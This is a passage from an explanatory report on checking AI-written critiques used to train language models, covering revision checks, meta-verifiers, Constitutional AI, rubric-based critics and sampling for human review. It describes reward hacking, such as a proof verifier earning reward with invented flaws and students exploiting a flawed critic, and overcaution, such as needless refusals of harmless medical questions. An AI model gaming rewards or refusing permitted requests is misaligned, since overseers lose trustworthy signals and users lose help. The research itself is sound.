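A strong reviser makes bad critiques look useful because it can often solve the problem without them. Given the Misplaced critique's claim that the "final division" is wrong, it may solve 3(x − 2) = 12 again and get x = 6. If the reviser always succeeds, the check removes no critiques. A weak reviser needs the critique more, so the check separates good critiques from bad ones better, but it also discards many sound ones.

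*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. A small model criticised the answers of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, which then revised them. In one comparison, the researchers took the most harmful critiques, those that had led Phi-4 to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and reused them on 16 of its answers to the same prompt. On IFEval, the test of instructions about form, at least one of the 16 revised answers was right for 88.0% of prompts, compared with 77.8% without critiques or revision.

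So Phi-4 did better on IFEval with critiques chosen for their harmfulness than with none. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, such critiques made almost no difference (83.3% compared with 83.8%). Jin and colleagues didn't have Phi-4 revise its answers without a critique, so the gain on IFEval may come entirely from the second attempt. In the CriticOPD experiments described earlier, a fixed sentence saying that the solution contained errors produced about two thirds of the gain. Developers could allow for this by also running the revision with such a sentence, and keeping a critique only if it leads to a better revision than the sentence does.

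Multiple-choice questions make false successes even more likely. If a question has four options and the critique says only that the chosen one is wrong, a reviser that guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time.

*Repeating the revision* is more reliable in theory. If each of eight revisions has an 80% chance of succeeding after a sound critique and a 40% chance after a wrong-reason one, keeping the critiques for which at least five succeed would leave about 613 sound and 43 wrong-reason critiques. Only 7% of those kept would be unsound, and the check would discard just 37 sound critiques. But this assumes that every wrong-reason critique has the same 40% chance. If the reviser instead always solves the problems that 40% of them concern and always fails on the rest, repetition won't remove any more of them than a single revision would.

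Yang, Wang and colleagues use repeated revision to make the reward in GC-RL less noisy. A critique earns 0.7 for a true verdict. The student then revises the answer n times, and if k revisions are correct, the critique earns an extra

0.7 × k/n if it called the answer wrong, or 0.1 × k/n if it called it correct.

The smaller bonus makes sense because a correct answer usually stays correct after revision, whatever the critique contains. To save computation, the experiment used only one revision per critique (n = 1), so each critique got either the whole bonus or none. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B got better at solving problems and at giving verdicts on MATH-500. This suggests that the revision carries information that the verdict doesn't, but whether repeating the revision would help remains untested.

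*SCRIT's self-validation* also tests the correction, but with the teacher model instead of the answer key. The model reads its own corrected solution, this time without the reference, and the critique is kept only if the model finds no error. Tang and colleagues had found this kind of judgement too uncritical, but it still rejected nearly half of the critiques, keeping 342,000 of 665,000.

The check was useful despite this weakness. When Tang and colleagues trained on 10,000 critiques without it, the correction score fell from 56.8 to 56.0 and the error-finding score fell from 40.2 to 37.2, slightly below the untrained model's 37.8. With a corpus of this size, the student improved at finding errors only when the critiques had passed the check.

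But the check also removed a larger share of the critiques on hard problems, so a student trained on the rest gets relatively few of them. About 92% of critiques passed on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 27% on olympiad problems. The teacher probably wrote worse critiques of solutions to the harder problems, but it may also have failed to complete or recognise good corrections.

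*MultiCritique's revision check* compares two critiques of the same answer. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4 judge which critique was better. Four models with about seven billion parameters then each revised the answer eight times with each critique. A reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, scored the revisions. The researchers kept the pair only if GPT-4's preferred critique also led to better revisions on average. According to an earlier version of the paper (2024), for mathematics they compared the final answers with the answer key instead.

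They used these pairs for reinforcement learning after a first round of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how well the student's scores for answers matched human scores, and how GPT-4 rated the student's written critiques from 1 to 10.

| Training | Agreement with human scores | Rating of written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.2 | 5.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with the revision check | 63.3 | 6.07 |
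| Reinforcement learning without it | 63.1 | 4.84 |

Without the revision check, reinforcement learning made the written critiques worse than before. The scores the student gave to answers were still nearly as good as with the check, so a test of verdicts or scores alone would have missed the damage.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is more reliable on some tasks than on others. If the model favours long or polished answers, the check will favour critiques that lead to them, whether or not the critiques are true.

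*OPCD*, Jin and colleagues' training method, adds a rubric to the revision check. A critique must lead to a correct answer and also be relevant and useful for guiding the revision. They added the rubric because a correct revision can follow a vague or irrelevant critique that did not contribute to the improvement. The rubric should remove a critique that addresses the wrong problem or only says "check your work". It may still accept the Misplaced critique, which is false but specific and relevant.

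Training with OPCD raised Phi-4's score on IFEval from 61.6% to a best result of 68.7%. It also raised a smaller model's score on science questions from 38.2% to 42.7%, though that score fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. Jin and colleagues didn't train a student on unfiltered critiques, or on critiques that had passed only one of the two tests, so their results don't show how much the filter or the rubric contributed.

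Revision checks are also weak when the original answer is correct. OPCD requires the revised answer to be correct, even if it is no improvement on the original. A critique that falsely flags a step in a correct solution therefore passes if the reviser ignores the flag. A verdict check would catch that critique only if it also called the whole answer wrong.

### Having a model judge the critique

In meta-critique, a model directly judges whether the critique's claims are true. This avoids crediting a critique when the reviser would have succeeded without it, but the judge can also make mistakes.

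Before Lan and colleagues formed their pairs, they used meta-critique to build the corpus for supervised fine-tuning:

1. GPT-4 and three other models separately criticise an answer. Each claim gives the location of a flaw, a description, a suggested repair, the criterion it violates and its severity.
2. GPT-4 sees all four critiques and puts each claim into one of seven quality categories.
3. GPT-4 merges the good claims into one critique, and corrects or removes the others.

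The critics don't discuss the answer with one another because in early tests they influenced each other and produced less varied critiques. Sorting individual claims can also preserve the true parts of a critique that contains a false claim, whereas the other checks keep or discard the whole critique.

Training on the merged critiques was only slightly better than training on GPT-4's alone. The student trained on merged critiques averaged a rating of 5.17 for its own critiques, and the student trained on GPT-4's averaged 5.07. Students of the other three models averaged between 4.84 and 5.01. Using only GPT-4 would have achieved most of the improvement at a much lower cost.

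Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model specifically for meta-critique. They were building a verifier that finds flaws in mathematical proofs, and noticed that it could earn full reward with invented flaws. Their solution works as follows:

1. Experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
2. The verifier learns to describe a proof's flaws and predict its score s. If it predicts s′, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.
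3. Experts score the verifier's descriptions. They check whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the predicted score.
4. A second model, the meta-verifier, learns to predict the experts' scores for these descriptions.
5. The verifier trains again, with the reward from step 2 multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.

Suppose the correct score for a proof is 0.5, and the verifier predicts 0.5 but bases this on a gap that doesn't exist. In step 2, the verifier receives the full reward of 1. In step 5, a meta-verifier that detects the error gives the verifier's description of the gap a 0, so the reward becomes 1 × 0 = 0.

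After this training, the average quality of the verifier's descriptions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predicted scores stayed equally accurate. MultiCritique also changed explanations a lot without changing the accuracy of the scores. But the 0.96 is the meta-verifier's rating, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier. Some of the rise may therefore come from descriptions that the meta-verifier rates more highly but that are no more correct.

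Expert grading of the finished system is better evidence. Experts gave its proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. When it couldn't fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof.

Lan and colleagues consider meta-critique much harder than criticising an answer, which is why they added the revision check, while Shao and colleagues consider it easier than finding flaws from scratch. The difference in their tasks may explain the disagreement. Checking whether a particular step in a proof has a particular gap is fairly easy, but sorting a comment on a conversation into one of seven categories requires much more judgement. Shao and colleagues also had expert scores to train on, while Lan and colleagues relied on instructions to GPT-4.

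Meta-critique helps much less with missed errors, because it reviews only the flaws that a critique mentions. Shao and colleagues therefore have the verifier examine each proof many times, then take the reports that gave the lowest score, which may be 0 or 0.5. If the meta-verifier confirms the flaws in enough of these reports, the proof gets that score. If no report describes a real flaw, the proof gets full marks. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its scores matched experts' judgements well.

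Running the verifier repeatedly works if it misses flaws at random. If it has only a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw each time, 64 independent attempts will all miss it less than once in a million proofs. But if the verifier never detects the flaw, the proof gets full marks however many times the verifier runs.

### Why a related checker may miss the teacher's errors

A model that shares the teacher's misconceptions will tend to accept critiques based on them. This is a particular concern when one model does several jobs. In SCRIT, the same Qwen model wrote the critiques, validated them, and sorted the original solutions into right and wrong. Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write critiques, sort them, merge them and rate the students' work. Even models from different companies share many errors.

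Suppose a checker examines the 900 critiques left by the verdict check, of which 650 are sound and 250 are wrong-reason. If it rejects 10% of the sound critiques and 80% of the wrong-reason ones, it keeps 585 sound and 50 wrong-reason critiques, so 8% of those it keeps are unsound. Now suppose that half of the wrong-reason critiques come from a misconception that the checker shares. It accepts all 125 of these and 25 of the others, so 20% of the critiques it keeps are unsound.

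The remaining errors are also more harmful. The shared misconception caused half of the wrong-reason critiques before the check, and it causes 125 of the 150 (83%) that remain. The check removed most of the scattered errors, which a student can average out, but kept the systematic ones, which the student is more likely to learn. Developers who see the share of unsound critiques fall from 28% to 20% could easily overestimate how much the corpus has improved.

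A revision check can have the same problem if the reviser and the teacher are related, but the answer key provides some protection. If both models have learned the same false rule, the revised answer will usually be wrong and won't match the key. SCRIT's self-validation lacks this protection because it doesn't compare the corrected answer with the key.

### Requiring evidence that can be checked

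The strongest check requires a critic to prove that an answer contains an error, using evidence that a checker can verify by looking at only a small part of the answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this evidence a witness. A witness could be a counterexample, a test that a program fails, an invalid step in a proof or two statements that contradict each other.

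In the algebra example, substituting x = 14/3 into 3(x − 2) gives 8 instead of 12, which proves that the answer is wrong. A critic can prove that the error is in the first line by setting x = 0, which makes 3(x − 2) equal −6 but 3x − 2 equal −2, so the two expressions aren't equivalent. Similar tests expose the bad critiques. Multiplying 14/3 by 3 gives 14, so the division is correct and the Misplaced critique is wrong about it. Substituting the Bad repair's x = 2 into 3(x − 2) gives 0 instead of 12.

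The obvious way to check a critique of a program is to run the code. This would have exposed Qwen3.5-122B's false trace of a correct program. It would also have confirmed the failure that gpt-oss-120B found in another program, and shown that the model's explanation of that failure was false. The tests can be faulty, as many in BigCodeBench were, but the teacher being a language model is no reason to expect them to share its misconceptions.

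Running an experiment checks a critique's explanation only if the critique makes a claim about the result. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a critic, Qwen-3.5-9B, that judges ideas for machine learning experiments. It first learned from about 11,000 critiques by Gemini, then received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched a label obtained by running the experiment, and −1 otherwise. Training on the critiques raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 62.4%, and the rewards raised it to 66.7%. The labels are more trustworthy than a model's opinion, but the reward checks only the verdict, so a critique that gives a false reason for the correct verdict still earns +1.

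Marro and colleagues developed witnesses to compare models on problems too hard for people to check in full, not to filter training data. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's. When a critic objected to an answer, the two sides could debate the claim. A panel of other models then decided whether the claim was valid, and people with advanced degrees settled cases where the panel wasn't unanimous.

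The results suggest that judging a specific objection is much easier than solving the problem. The models' critiques agreed with GPT-5.4, the standard, 88% to 96% of the time, although the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. Even GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models, judged disputes consistently with the human judges. These results are encouraging for automatic filtering, but GPT-5.4 may share some errors with the models it assessed.

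A valid witness proves that an answer is wrong, but the error it proves may be trivial, and the critique may still miss a serious one. A failed test also doesn't show which line caused the failure, so the critic may still give the wrong reason. The check catches a wrong reason only if the witness tests the critic's specific claim, as setting x = 0 does for the first line of the algebra example.

Approvals are a bigger difficulty, because an answer may be wrong even if no critic finds a valid witness against it. Marro and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), the answers contradicted each other, so at least one contained an error that every critic had missed. The share was 14% to 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% between the strongest models. The low figure for strong models is only partly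 reassuring, because two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

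## What changes when critiques teach conduct, where no answer key exists?

Developers also use critiques to teach a model how to behave, including which requests to refuse, what tone to take and when to admit doubt. A program can check some behavior, such as the number of words in a reply. Checks like this let OPCD use verified revisions to improve Phi-4's instruction-following. But no answer key exists for whether a model should discuss a user's medicines.

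A critique of conduct is correct if its statements about the answer are true, it applies a stated principle faithfully, and the principle is worth applying.

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?" and the model answers, "I'm sorry, I can't give advice about medicines. Please ask a doctor." This refusal is needless, because most healthy adults can take both at the usual doses. The table has four critiques a teacher might write. The first three apply a pharmacist principle: share what a pharmacist would share, and refuse only if an answer could cause serious harm. The last applies a silence principle: never discuss medicines.

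| Name | Text of the critique | True of the answer | Applied faithfully | Worth applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "The answer refuses a question that a pharmacist would answer. It should say that most adults can take both, and who should avoid ibuprofen." | yes | yes | yes |
| Invented | "The answer tells the user to take a double dose, which could cause serious harm." | no | yes | yes |
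| Stretched | "The answer gives no information about either medicine. That is right, because any question about medicines could end in serious harm." | yes | no | yes |
| Obedient | "The answer says nothing about either medicine, as the principle requires." | yes | yes | no |

Someone who checks the Obedient critique against the answer and the principle will find no error in the critique, but a student trained on it learns to refuse harmless questions. Whether a principle is worth applying also depends on the setting. For example, a railway company could sensibly forbid its ticketing assistant to discuss medicines.

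False statements about the answer are the easiest to catch. The critic in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which judges the work of agents, has to copy a passage word for word from the step where it finds a violation, and a program can search for that passage. This would expose the Invented critique, since the answer doesn't mention a dose. But the critic only has to quote when it reports a violation, so the Stretched and Obedient critiques would pass.

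Checking whether a critique applies its principle faithfully takes judgement, and principles can conflict. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed a critic that a good answer doesn't refuse a harmless question. They also instructed it to favour refusing to give details when a question requires up-to-date information. A question about this winter's flu vaccine is harmless and requires up-to-date information, so the critic could justify either verdict on an answer that refuses to give details.

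### Constitutional AI

The best-known method for teaching conduct from written principles is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced in a paper of the same name. They started with an assistant that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and proceeded as follows:

1. The assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
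2. The assistant criticises its answer under one of 16 principles, picked at random.
3. It revises the answer in light of the critique. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. A student, which has so far only learned from general text, trains to write the revisions in reply to the prompt. It also trains on ordinary helpful answers.
5. The student writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
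6. A feedback model reads both answers and a principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
7. A preference model learns to predict these judgements, along with human judgements of helpfulness.
8. The student trains by reinforcement learning, with the preference model's score as its reward.

The assistant wrote about 731,000 critiques over four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues read some of them but don't describe filtering them. False claims in the critiques can reach the student only through the revisions. In one version of step 6, the feedback model also writes its reasoning before it chooses, which amounts to a critique of both answers.

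Bai and colleagues found that critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were sometimes reasonable but "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The assistant gives advice, and the first critique rightly objects. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique calls it perfect. The second revision already calls stealing "unethical and illegal", but the third critique says the answer should point out that theft is illegal. The fourth critique says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing in the conversation suggests that the user is a child. The final revision drops the point about the law.

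Two of the four critiques are wrong, one about the answer and one about the user. They made the assistant add a plea not to commit a crime and then remove a true and useful statement. Neither made the answer dangerous, because the first revision had already removed the harmful advice.

### Why did poor critiques lead to better answers?

Bai and colleagues also had the assistant revise its answers without writing a critique first. They scored both kinds of revision with a preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. Writing a critique first clearly improved small models' scores, but large models' scores were only very slightly higher. They kept the critiques anyway because the critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. However, an inaccurate critique is poor evidence of why a model changed its answer.

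The simplest explanation is that a large model could already identify what to remove. Its instruction for the revision was to delete all harmful, unethical or illegal content, regardless of the critique. In the CriticOPD experiments, a fixed statement that a solution contained errors likewise produced most of the gain.

The choice of prompts also made the critiques' main verdict easy to get right. People or models had written every prompt to provoke harmful answers, so "this answer is harmful" was usually true of the first answer. Even if the critique exaggerated or misdescribed the harm, the revision would still make the answer less harmful.

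The harmlessness score also doesn't penalise the extra caution that an overstated critique produces in the next answer. When Bai and colleagues scored the same revisions for helpfulness alone, the scores fell with each revision. The results are therefore good evidence that flawed critiques can remove harmful advice, but they don't show that such critiques teach good judgement about harmless requests. The same tendency to overstate would lead the model to refuse the question about painkillers needlessly.

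Bai and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding two ordinary answers, produced without any critique, for each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts. The student was therefore also trained on many examples of the assistant simply answering.

### Rubrics and self-critique at Moonshot and DeepSeek

More recent systems often use a rubric, a list of criteria against which a critic judges an answer. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a system at the Chinese developer Moonshot. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request, then compares them in pairs and ranks them. It judges by three kinds of rubric:

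- Core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone.
- Prescriptive rubrics ban tricks that win undeserved rewards. An answer must not open with a compliment or explain how well it has met the request.
- For particular kinds of instruction, Moonshot's staff write further rubrics.

Moonshot discloses two measures to keep the critic accurate. K2 first learns to judge from a collection of preference data. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps training on K2's latest answers to tasks with verifiable results. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgement of tasks without them. The training could plausibly make the critic more careful and logically consistent, but learning to spot a wrong sum may not help it recognise a needless refusal. The description of the method includes no measurement of how well the skill transfers.

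Moonshot acknowledges that its rules may make K2 sound too certain when the right answer is unclear, because they penalise phrases such as "this may not be accurate" and reward a single clear recommendation. A critic could describe an answer accurately and apply these rules faithfully, yet still teach the student to leave out uncertainty, which would be a serious fault in an answer about a rare drug interaction. Neither of the two prescriptive rules that Moonshot prints mentions uncertainty, so either there are other rules or the critic applies the ban on self-praise too broadly.

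The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot extended this kind of critic to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents. Moonshot uses the critic in addition to rewards from verifiable results, with several alternative rubrics so that the student can't specialise in scoring well on one of them. The description includes no direct check of whether the critiques are true. Moonshot has since published *Kimi K3* (2026), so its current practice may differ.

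DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has its critic write the principles too. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether this helps. They had models score answers with no principles, with principles the model had written for that question, and with principles from GPT-4o, kept only if GPT-4o's scores under them agreed with the correct judgement. The table shows how often each critic identified the better answer on hard chat questions and on instructions about form.

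| Principles | GPT-4o, hard chat | GPT-4o, form | Gemma-2-27B, hard chat | Gemma-2-27B, form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Written by the critic | 75.9% | 55.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Unfiltered principles helped in only one of the four cases. Filtered principles helped in all four, but the filter used the correct judgements on the same test questions, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. Still, the result suggests that a model can write a reasonable-sounding principle that doesn't improve its verdicts.

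Liu and colleagues then trained a critic called DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10:

1. The model writes several sets of principles, critiques and scores for each question. Training keeps those whose scores put the right answer first, except where the question was so easy that every set did.
2. If the model fails, it may get another try after being told which answer is best.
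3. In reinforcement learning, the critic earns +1 if its scores put the right answer first, and −1 otherwise.

This again checks only the verdict, so a critique that invents a fault in the worse answer gets the same reward as one that finds a real fault. Liu and colleagues also noticed that critiques written with the hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek-GRM's developers also trained a "meta" reward model to pick out good critiques. It learned from the same comparison with the right answer, so it predicts whether a critique's verdict is correct, not whether its explanation is. Filtering with it still improved accuracy. On average over four benchmarks, a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement was right 67.9% of the time and a vote of 32 judgements 71.0%. A vote of the 16 that the meta model rated highest was right 72.8% of the time, which still left it disagreeing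 with the answer key in more than a quarter of cases.

### When the critic becomes the reward

A student that imitates a critic should make the critic's mistakes about as often as the critic does. Training the student for the critic's approval can be much worse, because the student learns to produce whatever the critic scores highly, including bad answers that the critic mistakes for good ones.

The training objective of Kimi K2 shows how this works. K2 writes K answers to a prompt x, and training minimises the average of

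[r(x, y) − r̄ − τ log(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))]².

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, r̄ is the average reward, π is the probability of the answer after the update and π_old its probability before. The constant τ limits how far the student can move. The square is zero when

log(π / π_old) = (r − r̄)/τ.

If the critic gives a certain kind of flawed answer d more reward than a sound one, the odds of the flawed answer are therefore multiplied by exp(d/τ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the student's answers have the flaw and d is twice τ. The odds then grow by a factor of about 7.4 per round:

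| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed answers | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

Real training takes smaller steps and rarely reaches this minimum, but it moves in the same direction. Random errors in the reward do less harm because they favour flawed answers as often as sound ones. Random and systematic errors therefore differ more here than in imitation, where a systematic error doesn't grow.

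A critic that only misses a flaw doesn't favor answers that contain it, so d is zero and the flaw doesn't spread by itself. It spreads if it comes with something the critic rewards. For example, a critic that can't tell whether a medical claim is supported, but scores a confident tone higher, will reward confident guesses over answers that honestly express doubt.

Bai and colleagues found that over-trained students became too harsh with users who made harmful requests, or ended most replies to those requests with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A sentence of reassurance may well improve a single reply, but judging replies one at a time doesn't penalise a student for adding it to nearly all of them.

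Evaluation can miss the harm done by a flawed critic if the same critic grades the results. In *MatrixReward* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplies the training reward and also grades all four benchmarks. The student's scores could rise because it improved, or because it learned what this judge wrongly approves. Telling these apart would take a different judge, preferably from another model family.

### Filtering critiques to build a better reward

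Yu and colleagues tried to improve the reward itself. Their method, Critic-RM, uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as its own teacher:

1. The model writes ten critiques of each of two answers, with a score from 1 to 10 in each critique.
2. The researchers keep the pair only if the average score is higher for the answer that the preference label marks as better. Most of these labels come from people.
3. The model either summarises the ten critiques or rates them and keeps the best two.
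4. The model trains to write these critiques, then to give a reward after reading the answer and a critique.

They compared this with a standard reward model, which gives a score without writing anything, and with CLoud, an earlier method that also writes critiques. All used the same preference data. The table shows how often each chose the better answer on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs.

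| Reward model | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| CLoud | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, top-rated critiques | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

Critic-RM's biggest gain over the standard model was on safety, the category closest to conduct. When Yu and colleagues left out the filter in step 2, the results were worse, particularly on hard chat. This supports checking critiques against human preferences before training on them. But the filter compares average scores over ten critiques, so it can keep a pair in which several critiques are false. The model then rates and summarises the critiques itself, so errors it makes consistently can survive those steps too.

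The safety average also hides uneven results. The version with top-rated critiques was right on 96.4% of the pairs that test whether it prefers a helpful answer to a needless refusal. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests a model should decline, it was right on only 77.2%. A student trained against this critic could therefore be rewarded for answering some requests it should refuse.

Yu and colleagues used Critic-RM to pick the best of 16 answers, not for reinforcement learning, and it picked better ones than the standard model did. Even this mild selection favours answers that the critic overrates. If 1% of answers have a flaw that gets the highest score, the chance that at least one of 16 has it is about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). With 256 answers, it is 92%.

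### What happens over repeated rounds?

In self-rewarding training, a model judges its own answers, trains on the judgements, and then judges its new answers. Its errors can compound in two ways. The student produces more of whatever the critic wrongly approves, as in the calculation above. If the next critic learns from judgements of those answers, its training data also contains more examples of the mistake being approved.

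If a critic slightly prefers needless refusals, the student learns to refuse more often. The next corpus then contains more refusals with favourable critiques, and a critic trained on it learns to approve refusals more readily. The loop doesn't correct this unless the model receives information from outside, such as human labels or the results of running code.

The comparison by Yu and colleagues includes one model that went through several rounds. The Self-taught Evaluator, based on Llama-3-70B, learns to judge pairs of answers from synthetic examples and its own judgements. Its accuracy changed as follows:

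| Version | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 69.0% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 83.9% |
| Round 2 | 75.4% | 81.7% | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Final | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 88.3% |

The overall score rose each time, but the safety score fell by 8.5 points between the second round and the final version. Voting over 32 judgements recovered only 1.5 points, so most of the new errors were probably systematic. The table doesn't show what caused them. The judge may have reinforced its own mistakes, or later training may have contained fewer safety examples. A developer who watched only the overall score would have missed the decline.

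These figures describe the judge, not a student model trained to get high ratings from it. A direct test would run the same self-rewarding loop with and without outside checks, and have people grade the answers after each round. None of the experiments described here did this.

### What limits the damage?

There is fairly strong reason not to expect runaway errors, at least with current methods, because every system described here has some outside source of information. In Constitutional AI, about 43% of the comparisons behind the reward were human judgements of helpfulness, which would counteract a critic that favoured needless refusals. Kimi K2's critic learns from tasks with verifiable results, and Critic-RM filters its critiques with human preferences.

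Varied principles may help too, because a student that scores well with the critic under one principle won't necessarily score well under another. Bai and colleagues found that drawing on 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one. The revised answers also became more diverse, though their harmlessness scores didn't improve. But one model applied all 16 principles, so its systematic errors could affect every judgement. Using several critics would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and models' errors are often correlated.

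Better rubrics can make a large difference. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B with rubrics built by a new method, RRD. The reward rose by about 150% to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for older rubrics. The students trained with RRD also did best on a separate benchmark of open-ended tasks, which is stronger evidence than the reward alone, since a student could also raise its reward by exploiting the rubrics.

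*Less confident labels* reduce the effect of each mistake. A preference model with scores r₁ and r₂ for two answers gives the first a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

of being better. If the critic's label gives that probability as p, the loss is lowest when r₁ − r₂ = log[p/(1 − p)]. A label of 99% asks for a difference of 4.6, and a label of 60% only 0.4. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning, it became almost certain of every choice, so Bai and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The students then gave less extreme answers. This treats true and false judgements alike, so it slows the student's drift towards a critic's systematic errors without changing its direction.

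Written critiques may make a reward harder to exploit. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, the good and bad answers mostly ended in different formats. When Yu and colleagues put both in the same format, the standard reward model's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, while the two versions of Critic-RM lost 0.7 and 0.4 points. The standard model had evidently relied more on the format, which a student could easily learn to copy.

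*The student's prior knowledge* also offers some protection against inaccurate critiques. Bai and colleagues' large models revised harmful answers about as well without a critique as with one, so they didn't depend on the critique being accurate. Prior knowledge is a weaker defence in reinforcement learning, because the student learns to do what earns the reward even when that conflicts with what it learned before. The constant τ in Kimi K2's objective slows this down, but each round starts from the latest student rather than the original, so the changes can accumulate.

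Human judgements of the finished models provide some reassurance. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers make over 18,000 comparisons between models' replies. The workers judged the students trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human judgements of harm, and Bai and colleagues found that the students trained with AI feedback were almost never evasive. Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. The crowdworkers and voters were independent of the critics, so their judgements can't simply reflect the critics' wrong approvals. But many people also prefer confident answers, so a popular vote is a poor test for the excessive certainty that Moonshot warns about.

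## How much human checking does a collection of critiques need?

Votes on a finished model can't show which of its training critiques were wrong, because models often improve despite flawed critiques. Someone has to read the critiques to find the errors, and has to decide how many to read.

Checking every critique by hand is slow. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by human reviewers and the rest by models. That is about seven minutes per judgement, counting two judgements for each of the 908 criticisms that two scientists judged. At that rate, one person would need about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, to check 50,000 critiques, and about 36 hours to check a sample of 300. Critiques of short algebra answers should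 take less time.

### What a random sample can establish

Suppose someone reads n critiques chosen at random and finds that a share p of them are bad. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Wang and colleagues checked 50 critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in about 10. The table shows what we can conclude from that sample, and what more we could conclude from larger samples with the same share of inaccurate critiques.

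| Critiques read | Bad ones found | 95% interval | Bad critiques in a corpus of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% | 5,600 to 16,500 |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% | 7,500 to 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% | 8,800 to 11,300 |

A developer learns the most per critique from the first 50 that people check. If half of them are bad, the developer should improve the teacher before having more checked. The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 200 critiques is about as informative for a corpus of five million as for one of 50,000.

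A corpus can contain bad critiques even if a checked sample has none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n critiques is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 critiques and a rate of 1%, that is about 5%, so a clean sample of 300 supports a rate below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 500 bad critiques in a corpus of 50,000. For a clean sample of n critiques, the limit is approximately 3/n.

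### Sampling the groups where errors may gather

Those 500 critiques do much more harm if they all make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of the corpus, or 1,000 critiques, concerns probability problems, and the teacher misjudges every one. A random sample of 300 would contain only about six of these critiques. They would add two percentage points to the overall error rate, an increase too small to cause alarm.

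Six critiques are also too few to rule out a problem in the group. Even if all six are good, up to 39% of the group could still be bad. Lowering that limit to 5% requires checking 59 critiques and finding them all good. A random sample of the whole collection would need about 3,000 critiques to include 59 from the group, but a reader can draw those 59 directly from the group.

This is stratified sampling, which divides the corpus into groups and draws a separate sample from each. The overall rate is then an average weighted by the size of the groups. Suppose a reader finds 30 bad critiques among 60 about probability and 24 among 240 about everything else. Pooling them gives 54 in 300, or 18%, but the correct estimate is

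0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 10% = 10.8%.

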